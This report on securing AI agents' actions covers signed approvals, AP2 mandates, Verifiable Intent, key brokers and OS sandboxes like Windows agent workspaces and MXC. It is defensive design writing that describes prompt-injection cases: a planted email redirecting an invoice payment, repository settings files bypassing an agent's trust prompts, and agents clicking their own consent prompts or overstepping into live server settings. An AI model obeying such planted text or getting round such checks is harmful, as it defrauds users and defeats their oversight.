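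Few companies adopted the system. In April 2023, Google announced a planned pilot in which customers of the Swiss bank UBS would confirm payments on Pixel 6 and 7 phones (Google, 2023). Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una proteccion de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that by January 2024, support had hardly spread beyond Google's own Pixel phones. By then, Android's engineers had moved to retire the feature. Johnson's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* explained that each phone maker had to maintain its own expensive display code and that few app developers used the feature. Johnson acknowledged that the alternatives were "less secure than Trusted UI", Google's name for the protected screen, but said that more phones had them.

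The feature's current status is unclear. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* shows that the engineers later reversed that change to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's documentation, last updated in February 2026, describes the feature without marking it as deprecated. Developers can still use it, but only on phones that support it, and a bank could not count on its customers having one. The feature failed commercially even though UBS and Google had a payment use for it, which is a warning for anyone who expects trusted displays to spread because agents need them.

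### Signing an action with a passkey

Passkeys are far more common than trusted displays, and a bank can use one to sign an action. WebAuthn, the browser standard behind passkeys, was designed for signing in. The website sends a random value called a challenge, and the key signs it to prove that it is present at that moment. To get an approval, the bank computes the challenge from the order instead:

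*c* = *H*(pay, 480 EUR, account ending in 4417, nonce, expiry)

The browser combines *c* with the website's address in a short record called the client data. The key then signs

*s* = Sign(*sk*, authenticator data ‖ *H*(client data))

where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The authenticator data contain a hash of the bank's site name, a flag that records the person's touch, and a counter. Before paying, the bank recomputes *c* from the order it is about to carry out and refuses if the result differs from the signed value.

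Most security keys, however, have no screen. The key receives a hash, blinks and waits for a touch. If malicious code controls the browser, it can display the supplier's account while sending the key a hash of an order to pay the attacker. The signature then proves that someone touched the key, but not that they knew what they were approving. The browser and the operating system under it are therefore part of the trusted computing base, even though the key is separate hardware.

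This gap is serious when the agent works in that same browser. A phone narrows it because the bank's app can show the order on the phone's own screen, so an attacker would have to compromise both the computer and the phone. A security key plugged into the agent's computer protects against key theft and remote use, but does little against a false display.

Secure Payment Confirmation, an extension of WebAuthn for payments, closes part of the gap. The browser displays the payment window and includes the payee and the amount in the data that the key signs, so a malicious web page cannot show one amount and request a signature on another. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* describes how the user can also approve a purchase on a shop's site with a passkey from the bank, without going to the bank's site. A compromised browser can still show false payment details. The standard also suits shopping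 better than invoices, because it identifies the payee by name or web address. The planted email changes only the account number, so a bank would have to match the name to the right account itself.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey security keys, is now promoting signatures on actions as well as logins. Its version 5.8 firmware, released in July (Yubico, 2026), includes a preview of an extension that signs a message exactly as an application supplies it. Yubico's *Beyond the login* suggests requiring a person's touch before an agent changes the structure of a live database. The extension uses a separate key pair that cannot sign anyone in, so an application cannot pass off a login as an approval. But the signed message no longer includes the website's address automatically, so developers have to add it themselves. The key also still has no screen. Yubico warns that the extension will probably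 change before the standard is final.

### Approval products for agents

IBM, Auth0 and Yubico presented a joint system for companies in March 2026. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, described it in a post written with Yubico. An IBM agent proposes an action, and policy software decides whether a person has to approve it. Suggested actions for approval include transfers above a set amount, payments to new counterparties and releases of code to critical systems. When approval is required, Auth0's software sends the responsible person a request, such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", through a channel separate from the agent. The person reads the request and taps a YubiKey to approve it.

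Kaul writes that the tap proves a specific person was present and that nobody can replay the authorisation. The post does not establish that the key signs the text of the request. If the tap only confirms the person's identity, the companies' servers have to ensure that the executed transfer matches the approved one, and an auditor has to trust those servers.

The sample message would also fail in the invoice example. It names the vendor but gives no account number, and the attacker has left the vendor's name unchanged. The rule about new counterparties might catch the payment, but only if the policy software identifies a counterparty by account number. A company could fix both problems by adding the account number to the message and the rule.

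A signature also achieves nothing unless other software refuses to act without it. In a Yubico brochure, Albert Biketi, the company's chief product and technology officer, calls hardware proof of approval without such enforcement "a signature with no enforcement point". Yubico addressed this in a separate product with the security company Delinea, also in March 2026. As Yubico (2026) describes it, a token backed by a YubiKey records a person's authorisation, and Delinea's software uses that token when it controls an agent's access to other systems.

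1Password launched a consumer product, 1Password for Agents, in October, with integrations for agents from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and others (1Password, 2026). When an agent reaches a login page, it identifies itself to 1Password with its own key. The user sees which password the agent is requesting and why, and approves or refuses on their own device. 1Password then fills in the password and removes it from the page before the agent continues, so the agent never sees it.

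This works well against theft, because an agent cannot leak a password it has never read. But the user approves only the login, which can lead to any number of payments from a bank account. 1Password tells users that an agent may take actions in the account after it signs in, and that what it does there depends on the agent and the website. In the invoice example, even with 1Password working as designed, the user would approve the login and the agent would pay the account ending in 9052. Only a separate confirmation by the bank could stop the payment.

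In 1Password's earlier integration with Claude, the user approves requests on the same Mac that runs Claude, rather than on a separate device. 1Password treats everything in the agent's request as unverified and displays it as plain text, so a planted instruction cannot imitate the program's own window. The company acknowledges that malicious code running with the user's privileges on the Mac could still interfere.

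### When the signer is away

People use agents so that work continues without them, but the work stops if a rule requires their touch. Software developer Phil Haack described this problem on the blog Haacked in July 2026. Haack's main computer runs the coding agent Claude Code all day, often while Haack is out. Haack signs every commit, which is a recorded change to the code, with a key in the computer's Secure Enclave. Each signature needs a fingerprint, and when Haack was out, the request appeared on a laptop with nobody there to approve it.

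Haack still approves signing with a physical gesture, but can now do it on another device. When Haack connects from that device, the main computer forwards its signing requests there, and the device signs with its own key after a face scan or a double-click on a watch. GitHub has the public keys of all the devices and accepts any of them. For a while, a configuration error sent some requests back to the main computer, where nobody was present to approve them, so the agent's commits stalled.

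The same account shows how easily the touch requirement weakens. The program that manages Haack's keys can keep an approval active for a period, during which it signs anything without a prompt. Haack advises keeping the period short. A user can also create a key that requires no approval, which lets any program running as that user obtain signatures without the user noticing. When Haack has no suitable connection, the commits go unsigned, and Haack signs them all later in "a satisfying little drumroll of Touch ID prompts". A person who touches a sensor twenty times in a row for work that an agent finished hours ago is probably not considering each change.

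Unsigned commits do little harm here, because Haack's changes exist either way and GitHub only marks the signed ones as verified. But a bank that enforces approvals would leave the invoice unpaid until the user returned. That delay is minor for one invoice. When an agent takes hundreds of actions a day, the user either delays its work or starts looking for a setting that stops the approval requests.

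European regulators faced the same pressure and wrote exceptions into the payment rules. Banks may skip the approval for online payments of up to 30 euros, within limits on their total or number, and for payments that their risk analysis rates as safe. They may also skip it for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for any payee on a list that the customer has approved. In the invoice example, if the supplier's account were on that list, the agent could pay the genuine invoice while the user slept. The account ending in 9052 would not be on the list, so the bank could not use that exception, and the user would have to approve any attempt to add the account.

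## The case for signing limits in advance and letting the agent act within them

The European exception for approved payees works because the user has already decided who may receive money. A mandate applies the same idea to an agent's work in general. The user signs a statement of limits once, and the agent can act many times within them without asking again. A request outside the limits fails or goes back to the user for approval.

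The main argument for mandates is that approving every action uses up much of the time an agent saves. A small firm's agent might pay sixty invoices a month. With a mandate, the user makes one decision for all of them and has time to read the mandate properly. Bank customers already accept this arrangement with direct debits, which let an electricity company collect a different amount each month under one authorisation.

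The user can also sign the limits before the agent opens any mail, so a planted email can't change them. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan at that stage too, but software on the agent's side has to enforce it. With a mandate, the bank enforces the limits, so they hold even if an attacker controls the agent's whole computer.

### Authority that can only shrink

Limits are worth little if the agent can loosen them or hand its authority to a second agent without them. Researchers at Google published an influential solution in 2014, a kind of token called a macaroon. It relies on HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key. Suppose the bank has a secret *K* and gives the user a token *t*₀, to which the user adds two limits:

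*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "pay from the user's account")

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "at most 500 EUR")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "only to the account ending in 4417")

The user gives the agent *t*₂ and the three lines of text. When the agent asks for a payment, the bank recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with *t*₂ and checks the payment against each limit. The agent can add a fourth line, such as "only before Friday", and pass the result to a helper agent. The agent cannot remove the line about the account, because that would require *t*₁, which nobody can compute from *t*₂. Anyone who holds the token can therefore reduce its authority without contacting the bank, but cannot increase it.

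A basic macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can use it within its limits. Designers can avoid this by building the chain from digital signatures, where each link names the public key that must sign the next one. A thief then needs the agent's private key as well as the token. SPT-Txn, a 2026 IETF draft for agents, combines a narrowing chain with short-lived tokens that each cover one action on one resource.

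### Open and closed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed chains to purchases. Google announced it in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

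AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may fill several of them:

- The shopping agent finds what the user wants, assembles the order and pays.
- The trusted surface shows the user a mandate and obtains consent.
- The merchant supplies the goods, or in the invoice example has already supplied them.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a payment token for each approved order.
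- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.

The trusted surface must not contain a language model. The merchant and the payment companies may use one, but ordinary code has to do all the checking.

Each purchase involves two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the credential provider. Splitting them keeps the user's budget from the merchant and the shopping list from the payment companies. Both start out open, meaning that they contain limits but no particular order. The agent later adds a closed mandate for one exact order. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the sequence for a user who will be absent:

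1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Each includes the agent's public key in a field named `cnf`, short for confirmation.
2. The trusted surface displays both. The user consents, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The user can now leave.
3. The agent assembles an order. The merchant signs a record of it, called the checkout, and sends it to the agent.
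4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order, and signs them with its own private key. Each contains a hash of the open mandate behind it and a hash of the merchant's checkout.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It verifies the signature on the open one, uses the key in `cnf` to verify the agent's signature on the closed one, and compares the payment with every limit. If everything passes, it releases a payment token.
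6. The merchant receives the token and the two checkout mandates. It confirms that the hash matches the order it signed, checks the limits on the order and asks its processor to collect the money. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt, which contains a hash of the closed mandate they acted on.

The `cnf` field makes a stolen open mandate useless without the agent's private key. The hashes stop an attacker from combining a closed mandate with an open one that has looser limits, or from moving a payment to a different order. In a dispute, a bank or a court can use the mandates and receipts to see what the user permitted, what the agent ordered and what each company accepted.

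If the user is present, the process is shorter because the trusted surface shows the finished order and the user approves closed mandates directly. AP2 also uses this direct approval as a fallback. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to reject any limit it does not recognise. The verifier can then return an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the agent can bring the user back to approve the exact order.

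An agent might try to avoid these checks by placing an order without a mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping standard that works with AP2. Its *AP2 Mandates* requires the merchant to refuse to complete an order that has no checkout mandate, once the merchant and the agent's platform have both declared support for AP2.

### Two ways to sign

AP2 allows either the user or the company that provides the agent to vouch for the user's consent.

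A user credential is a digital credential that an issuer, such as a bank, gives to the user's wallet and ties to a key on the user's device. The wallet signs the mandate with that key. A merchant that trusts the issuer can accept mandates for any agent the user chooses, even one the merchant has never dealt with.

With a trusted agent provider, the company behind the agent shows the user the mandate in its own app and signs it with a company key. This is simpler because nobody has to issue credentials to users, but every merchant and payment company has to decide which agent providers to trust. The provider must also keep its agent from using the company key on its own. The signature is the company's assurance that the user agreed, so the company has a power it would not have if the user held the key.

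Both methods depend on the trusted surface, which AP2 defines fairly loosely. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, it can be a browser, a bank's app or an ordinary part of the shopping agent's own app. None of these has to be a trusted display, so malicious code on the phone or laptop could show the user one set of limits and obtain a signature on another.

AP2's sample request to a wallet shows how this could happen even without malicious code. The agent constructs the request, which contains one object with text for the confirmation screen, including the merchant's name and the amount, and another with the mandates that the wallet will sign. A poorly designed wallet could display the first and sign the second without comparing them, so a misled agent could show the user a harmless purchase while the wallet signs a different one. AP2 requires the surface to display the mandate's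 own content, so a compliant wallet has to compare the two objects or ignore the agent's text.

The agent also drafts the limits. If it has already read the planted email, it may write the attacker's account number into the mandate, and the user has to notice this before signing. This is a good reason to sign limits before the agent reads new mail, and to take account numbers from saved payees.

### A mandate for the 480-euro invoice

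Suppose the user signs the following open payment mandate before the agent opens its inbox. The field names are simplified here.

```
type        open payment mandate
payees      Supplier, merchant ID 17, supplier.example
amount      at most 50000 cents, EUR
pay from    the user's current account
order       hash of the open checkout mandate
account     ends in 4417    (an added limit)
cnf         the agent's public key
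expires     tomorrow, 18:00
signature   made with the user's key
```

The open checkout mandate limits the agent to one item, the supplier's invoice. The agent now makes one of two requests. In the first, it uses the account number on the genuine invoice. In the second, it has followed the planted email. The credential provider checks each request as follows:

| Check | Genuine invoice | Planted email |
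|---|---|---|
| User's signature on the open mandate | Valid | Valid |
| Agent's signature on the closed mandate | Valid | Valid |
| Expiry | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |
| Payee is on the list | Yes | Yes, the name is unchanged |
| Amount | 480 is below 500 | 480 is below 500 |
| Account | 4417 matches | 9052 does not match |
| Result | Accepted | Refused |

After the refusal, the credential provider returns a signed receipt with the error `invalid_mandate`, which AP2 treats as final. The agent can't change the account limit, because the user's signature covers it. For privacy, AP2 lets the agent hide entries on some lists, such as the names of other permitted payees. This doesn't help an attacker, because the payee must be among the entries the agent reveals.

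Only one row of the table distinguishes the two requests, and AP2 does not include that row. AP2's *Payment Mandate* describes a payee with an identifier, a name and an optional website, but has no field for a bank account. With the standard limits alone, the provider could accept both requests.

The omission makes more sense for card payments, where the merchant's processor collects the money and nobody copies an account number from an email. AP2 began with cards, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists real-time bank transfers as future work. Anyone using AP2 for transfers now can define an extra limit, as in the example, by giving it a unique name, a list of fields and a rule for evaluating it. A provider that doesn't recognize the new limit has to refuse the payment, so the user might have to approve it in person, but the money would not go to the attacker. The provider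 could instead look up the supplier's account in its own records and ignore the number the agent supplies.

Other details are unfinished. The maximum amount should be a whole number of cents, but the documentation's example gives 100.50. If a wallet and a bank read the field differently, the user's limit could be wrong by a factor of 100. The supplier also needs software that can sign an order, because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* bases the merchant's checks on that signed order. A supplier who only emails a PDF cannot take part.

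### Using one mandate twice

A mandate for one invoice should authorize only one payment. In AP2, the shopping agent is mainly responsible for preventing a second use, and it may not reuse an open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt. The AP2 security page addresses this rule to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, although the same page treats every model as a possible attacker. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

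A misled agent that ignored the rule could sign five closed mandates for five orders below 500 euros each. Each would pass every limit, so the user's cap would apply to each payment and not to the total. In the invoice example, all the money would still go to the supplier, who might return it. The risk is greater with a looser mandate, such as permission to buy from any of twenty shops, if an attacker runs one of them.

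With an AP2 mandate intended for repeated use, a user can allow, for example, one payment a month, at most twelve payments and a total budget of 6,000 euros. Whoever checks the budget has to keep a running total of approved payments. AP2 has no equivalent requirement for a mandate that should work only once.

AP2's implementation guidance suggests a simple fix for part of the problem on the agent's side, which is to have ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. If the model cannot reach that code or the key, planted text cannot produce a second signature. Malicious code that controls the agent's machine, or a dishonest company that runs the agent, still can. To stop them, the credential provider or the card network has to record which open mandates an agent has already used.

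There is little evidence that verifiers do this. Cycles, a third-party add-on, reserves a mandate before a payment, then marks it as used if the payment succeeds or releases it if the payment fails. This is a sensible method, but AP2 does not require anyone to install Cycles.

Four eBay researchers have done the most detailed work on the problem. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out that a mandate can be reused without an attacker. Agents routinely repeat a request when a connection fails, and several copies of an agent may work on the same task at once. Valid mandates can also end up in debugging logs, where anyone with access can copy them.

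Their solution is a gateway between the agent and the payment system. After checking the signature and the age of a mandate, it makes two further checks. It first computes

*H*(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

from the incoming request and compares this with the value in the signed mandate. This stops someone from using a mandate meant for one merchant or task with another. Then it looks up the mandate's nonce in a register and, in the same indivisible step, marks it as used. If two copies of a request arrive at the same moment, only one can succeed.

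A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the simulated attacks, while the full gateway stopped all of them without rejecting any valid request. With the register alone, the gateway stopped repeated requests but not redirected ones, and with the context check alone, it stopped redirected requests but not repeated ones. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds, most of it spent on the signature.

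The rates of 0% and 100% follow from the design, since the simpler verifier had no code that could detect reuse. The simulation is more useful for showing that the two checks add little overhead and that neither can replace the other. The simulation dates from February, before AP2 version 0.2, in which each closed payment mandate contains the hash of one order signed by the merchant. That should prevent most redirection, but AP2's rule on reuse still depends on the agent.

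The register would need a change before it could stop a misled agent under version 0.2. Every new closed mandate can have a new nonce, so five of them would look like five first uses. The credential provider would have to record the hash of the open mandate instead, and keep it until that mandate expires. The eBay gateway deletes each nonce after 60 seconds, which is too short for an open mandate that lasts a day or a month. Longer storage would need little space, because ten million 32-byte hashes take up about 320 megabytes. If the mandate allows several cards or accounts, however, two providers could each treat a use as the first, which a user can avoid by naming only one card or account.

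Even a perfect register cannot stop an agent from misusing a mandate once, within the mandate's limits. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway cannot stop a misled agent from obtaining a valid mandate for a harmful purpose.

### Verifiable Intent's layers and lifetimes

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which Mastercard developed with Google, is a draft format for the signed evidence behind a purchase. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 coordinates the companies and Verifiable Intent proves what the user authorised. Verifiable Intent can also work without AP2. It divides the evidence into three layers, and the key named in each layer signs the next.

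| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, card details and device key | About a year |
| 2, user present | The user's device | The final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | The user's device | The limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, only if the user is absent | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final order, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

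The lifetimes reflect how much damage a stolen item could do. Layer 1 can last a year because it authorises no purchase by itself. Layer 3 covers one exact payment and needs to last only long enough for the companies to process it. Layer 2's lifetime is harder to choose when the user is absent. A thief who copies the agent's key and this layer on the first day of a 30-day mandate can buy things within the user's limits until the mandate expires or someone revokes it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The mandates in its worked examples last one hour, which is long enough to pay an invoice but too short to wait for a concert ticket to go on sale.

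Verifiable Intent requires the user's own device key for the second layer, so it has no equivalent of AP2's company-held key. A bank that receives the full chain can trace a payment from the agent's signature to the user's device, and from there to the provider that issued the user's credential. The payment and the order in the third layer must also contain the same hash, so an agent cannot show the card network one purchase and the merchant another.

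Mastercard distinguishes limits that software can enforce, such as amounts, payees and merchants, from descriptions that only inform, such as a product's name, brand, colour and size. If a user asks for a blue racket for less than 300 dollars from a particular shop, the card network can enforce the price and the shop but not the colour.

### The Agent Authenticator

AP2 and Verifiable Intent cover purchases, but an agent that pushes code or publishes packages needs limits too. In November 2026, Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator, a key broker that keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and applies mandates to online services in general.

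The user signs each mandate with a passkey. The authenticator shows the mandate in plain language, on the same computer or on the user's phone, and uses the hash of the mandate as the passkey's challenge, as a bank can for a single payment. Existing passkeys would therefore work without changes. The mandate names the agent's key, the services the agent may use and what the agent may do there. It also lists actions that need a fresh approval, and sets an expiry and a minimum standard of hardware protection.

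Each agent has a different key for each service. A key for the code host is useless at the bank, and if one key causes trouble, the user can revoke it without affecting the others. When the agent asks for an action, the runtime, not the model, supplies the service's address, so planted text cannot redirect a signature. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs a record that contains the address, the service's nonce, the action and two flags:

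- `mb` means that the action is within the mandate.
- `ha` means that a human approved this specific action.

The service checks both flags itself instead of relying on the agent's claims. It compares the action with its own registered copy of the mandate. When `ha` is set, the record must also include a passkey signature over the record's hash, and the service verifies that signature. A bank could therefore distinguish a payment the user had seen from one the agent made on its own.

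For the invoice, the mandate might permit payments of up to 500 euros to the account ending in 4417 and require approval for any other account. The authenticator would sign the genuine payment immediately, with only `mb` set. If the agent had followed the planted email, the authenticator would send the amount and the new account number to the user's phone. The user would review one unusual payment instead of sixty routine ones, which is probably the best use of approvals.

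An agent can pass work to another agent only if its mandate allows this. The second agent's mandate cannot add services or actions, expire later than the first, or accept weaker hardware protection. When a job moves from a laptop to a cloud server, the cloud agent gets a new key under a narrower mandate, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

Ganesan has not built the system and reports no measurements of its speed or ease of use. The security analysis is informal, with a mathematical check of the protocol planned. One known weakness is that malicious code on the same machine might pose as the agent and use its mandate, because most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature. The code could not forge the user's passkey signature for actions that need approval.

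Services would also have to add support for checking these records. The design reuses existing login standards to make this easier. If a service supports none of them, a broker can obtain an old-style token and use it without showing it to the model, but the service then cannot check the mandate itself.

### Standards work at FIDO and EMVCo

In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that two of its working groups would develop standards for agents. A new group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate tasks to agents and how services recognise those agents. The payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as the starting point for specifications on purchases. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as contributions that the group will evaluate and develop further, so the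 final rules may differ from AP2 v0.2 and could require verifiers to reject reused mandates.

Neither group appears to have published a final standard by December 2026. AP2's documentation still described version 0.2 in August, and Ganesan's November paper mentions only that FIDO had formed the groups. A bank that adopts AP2 now will probably have to revise its software later.

EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, does not appear to have published a mandate format of its own, but Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* lists EMVCo's specifications among those it builds on. AP2's sample request asks the user's wallet for a digital card credential with an EMVCo type name. The sample credential identifies the card by its network and last four digits, which helps a bank recognise the card but does not limit what an agent may buy.

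## The case for the operating system holding the agent's permissions and keys

A mandate limits what an agent can do at a bank or shop that checks the mandate. The bank or shop doesn't check what the agent does on the user's own computer, where it might read a tax return, delete a folder or copy a password from the clipboard. The operating system can control all of this. It already decides whether a program may open a file, connect to a network or request a signature from the hardware key store. In this proposal, the operating system gives the agent its own narrow set of permissions, and a key broker that the agent cannot alter decides when to sign.

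The main argument is that the controls should run outside the agent they restrain. As Microsoft wrote in *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Ganesan reviews attacks on coding agents in which settings files inside a code repository bypassed the agent's own prompts about whether to trust that repository. The safeguard ran inside the program it was meant to restrain, so whatever misled the program could also disable the safeguard.

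Permissions also help when there is no attacker. In Microsoft's example, a developer asks an agent to update a website, and the agent decides the fastest way is to change the settings of the live server. That may be reasonable, but the developer never meant to allow it. If the agent has permission only to read those settings, the change fails whatever the model decides.

Permissions interrupt the user less than approvals do. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that human review made Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft agent that helps run cloud services, safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials had the opposite effect. Microsoft compromised by moving control out of the model and into the software around it.

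### From the user's rights to single files

On Windows, macOS and Linux, a program traditionally has all the rights of the user who starts it. This rule comes from shared computers, where the system had to protect users from each other and assumed that they trusted their own programs. An agent started this way can read the user's server login keys and the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites. The operating system checks which user owns the process, so it treats the agent as the user.

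Phones, by contrast, restrict each app separately. Android gives each app its own user ID, a mechanism once used to separate people, so a game cannot open a banking app's private files. An app also needs the user's permission to use the camera or read the contacts. iPhones isolate apps and require consent in a similar way.

macOS combines the two approaches. Programs start with most of the user's rights, but the system asks before they open certain folders, photos or contacts. One permission, Full Disk Access, removes most of these barriers at once. Bergmann (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2*, explains that backup programs need it to copy a whole Mac, and that more and more AI apps now request it too.

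Linux lets a program give up rights before it runs code that it doesn't trust. An agent runtime can use two features of the kernel, Landlock and seccomp, to confine a tool call:

1. The runtime starts a new process for the tool call.
2. The process gives the kernel a list of Landlock rules, for example that it may read and write one project folder and read the system's libraries. The kernel will refuse access to other files.
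3. The process adds a seccomp filter, which blocks chosen requests to the kernel, such as opening a network connection.
4. Only then does the process run the code that the model wrote. The code and any programs it starts inherit the restrictions and cannot remove them.

Seccomp and Landlock complement each other. A seccomp filter can detect when a program tries to open a file but cannot read the file's name, so it cannot protect one folder and leave another open, which Landlock can do.

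Hardy's capabilities go further, because each one grants access to a single object. Landlock does not affect files that a process already has open, so the runtime can open the invoice itself and pass the open file to a process that has no other file access. The file dialog in a sandboxed Mac app works similarly. The system draws the dialog, the user picks a file, and the app receives access to that file. Choosing the file grants the permission, so no separate prompt is needed.

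### Agent permissions in December 2026

Windows has the most features made specifically for agents. One is the agent workspace, a separate desktop session where the agent works under its own Windows account. Microsoft says users can share files with that account as they would with family or coworkers on the same PC (Thurrott, *Microsoft Explains How It Will Secure AI Agents in Windows 11*). In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to defend the workspace as a recognised security boundary. The feature was still an experimental preview when Microsoft last updated its support page in December 2025.

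The other is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available in October 2026. A developer writes a policy listing the folders and network destinations a piece of code may use, and MXC translates it into existing operating-system controls. Origin examined the source code of the June preview and found ten mechanisms behind the one policy format, from the sandbox that Windows uses for store apps to small virtual machines. On Linux, MXC uses Bubblewrap, which combines seccomp with a restricted view of the system, and on macOS it uses Apple's Seatbelt sandbox.

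MXC was still incomplete a few months ago, before its general release, when its documentation warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the preview, lists several gaps. On Windows, developers could not yet block access to specific paths. On Linux and macOS, programs could ignore the proxy meant to filter their network traffic. General availability means that Microsoft considers MXC ready for ordinary use, but a public record of failed attacks would be stronger evidence of its security.

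*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that support MXC, with Anthropic's Claude Code to follow. Codex and Claude Code also have their own sandboxes for macOS and Linux. How much a container protects depends on which parts of the agent run inside it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a set-up for coding agents in which the agent runs in the user's session and its tool calls can run in containers. The agent's runtime therefore keeps the user's rights, and a flaw in it can expose everything that the containers protect.

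Apple is dividing Full Disk Access into narrower permissions. It announced stricter rules in October and introduced them in a test version of macOS 27.3 in November. Users can now set permissions app by app and see stronger warnings before they grant full access (Pandey, *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access*, 2026). A later test version added Private Folders, which lets an app ask for specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk (Pandey, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, 2026). These changes do not give the agent an account of its own.

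On iPhones, an app can offer specific actions to the system through a framework called App Intents, and Apple's assistant, Siri AI, can carry them out. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asks Apple whether the system provides a standard confirmation screen for these actions or each developer has to build one, and whether an action can declare how risky it is. Users would recognise a standard screen more easily, and a declared risk level would let the system require confirmation even if the model would have proceeded without it.

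Android has a similar framework, AppFunctions, in which a program needs a special permission to call another app's functions. An agent can also use an accessibility service, which is built for disabled people and can read the screen and press buttons in other apps. A user who grants an agent this access gives up much of the separation between apps.

### The invoice in a Windows agent workspace

Suppose the user has saved the supplier's invoice in the Downloads folder and wants an agent in a Windows workspace to pay it. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the permissions this involves. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer. Windows then creates the agent's account.

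The agent can request access to six folders of the user's personal files: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user chooses "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, and the choice covers all six folders. In this example, the user has chosen "Ask every time" and has allowed the agent to use a connector, a small program that links the agent to the mail app. The agent has read the planted email.

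| What the agent tries to do | What Windows does |
|---|---|
| Read a server key elsewhere in the user's personal files | Refuses |
| Read the invoice in Downloads | Asks the user, then allows it |
| Read the mail through the connector | Allows it, because the user has given permission |
| Open a banking app installed for all users | Allows it |
| Pay 480 euros to the account ending in 4417 | Does not examine the payment |
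| Pay 480 euros to the account ending in 9052 | Does not examine the payment |

The workspace protects the server key, the kind of secret that Kukuy obtained from an OpenClaw agent by email. It also separates the agent from the browser where the user is already signed in to the bank, so someone has to sign the agent in first. Once the agent is signed in, Windows does not stop a wrong payment from reaching the bank.

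The folder permission is broad too. To read one invoice, the agent gets access to folders where many people keep their tax returns and contracts, and it can change the files as well as read them. A file dialog that let the user share only the invoice would expose much less.

The agent's separate account helps with later review because Windows can record that the agent, not the user, opened the banking app. But that record stays on the computer, and the bank still sees an ordinary customer session.

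### "Send mail" covers good and bad mail

Windows did not stop the payment to the wrong account because its permissions cover apps, folders and network addresses, not account numbers. The right and wrong payments are both encrypted data sent to the same bank, so the operating system cannot tell them apart. Similarly, an agent needs permission to send mail so it can answer the supplier, but that permission also lets it send the user's contracts to an attacker.

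Developers can narrow the gap by offering smaller actions. If a banking app had one action for paying a saved payee and another for adding a payee, the user could grant the agent only the first. The payment to the account ending in 9052 would then fail, because nobody had saved that account. A mail app could separate replies to known contacts from messages to new addresses. The operating system would enforce the permission, but the bank's developers would have to divide the actions sensibly, and the app would have to check the payee.

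Combinations of permissions also matter. An agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send data over a network. A careful user could split these permissions between separate agents, but paying an invoice by email requires both, as do many of the jobs people want an agent for.

### Consent prompts that the agent cannot click

The operating system cannot judge the content of an action, so it often asks the user to approve it. But an agent that works through the screen could click "Allow" itself, or open the settings page and change "Ask every time" to "Allow always".

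A protected prompt avoids this by giving the user a trusted path to the operating system, which accepts an answer only from the real keyboard, mouse or fingerprint sensor. The system also takes the requesting program's name from its own records, because an agent that could write its own description might call itself a system update. Windows already does much of this when a program asks for administrator rights. By default, it switches to a separate desktop where ordinary programs cannot draw or click. The agent's settings page needs the same protection, or the agent could bypass the prompt.

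Separate sessions achieve something similar for ordinary work. The agent's clicks go to its own desktop, while the consent prompt appears on the user's. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that MXC's version separates the agent from the user's screen, clipboard and input devices, which reduces the risk of fake windows and simulated clicks. But Microsoft planned for the first release to support only sessions without a desktop, which do not suit an agent that has to click through a bank's website.

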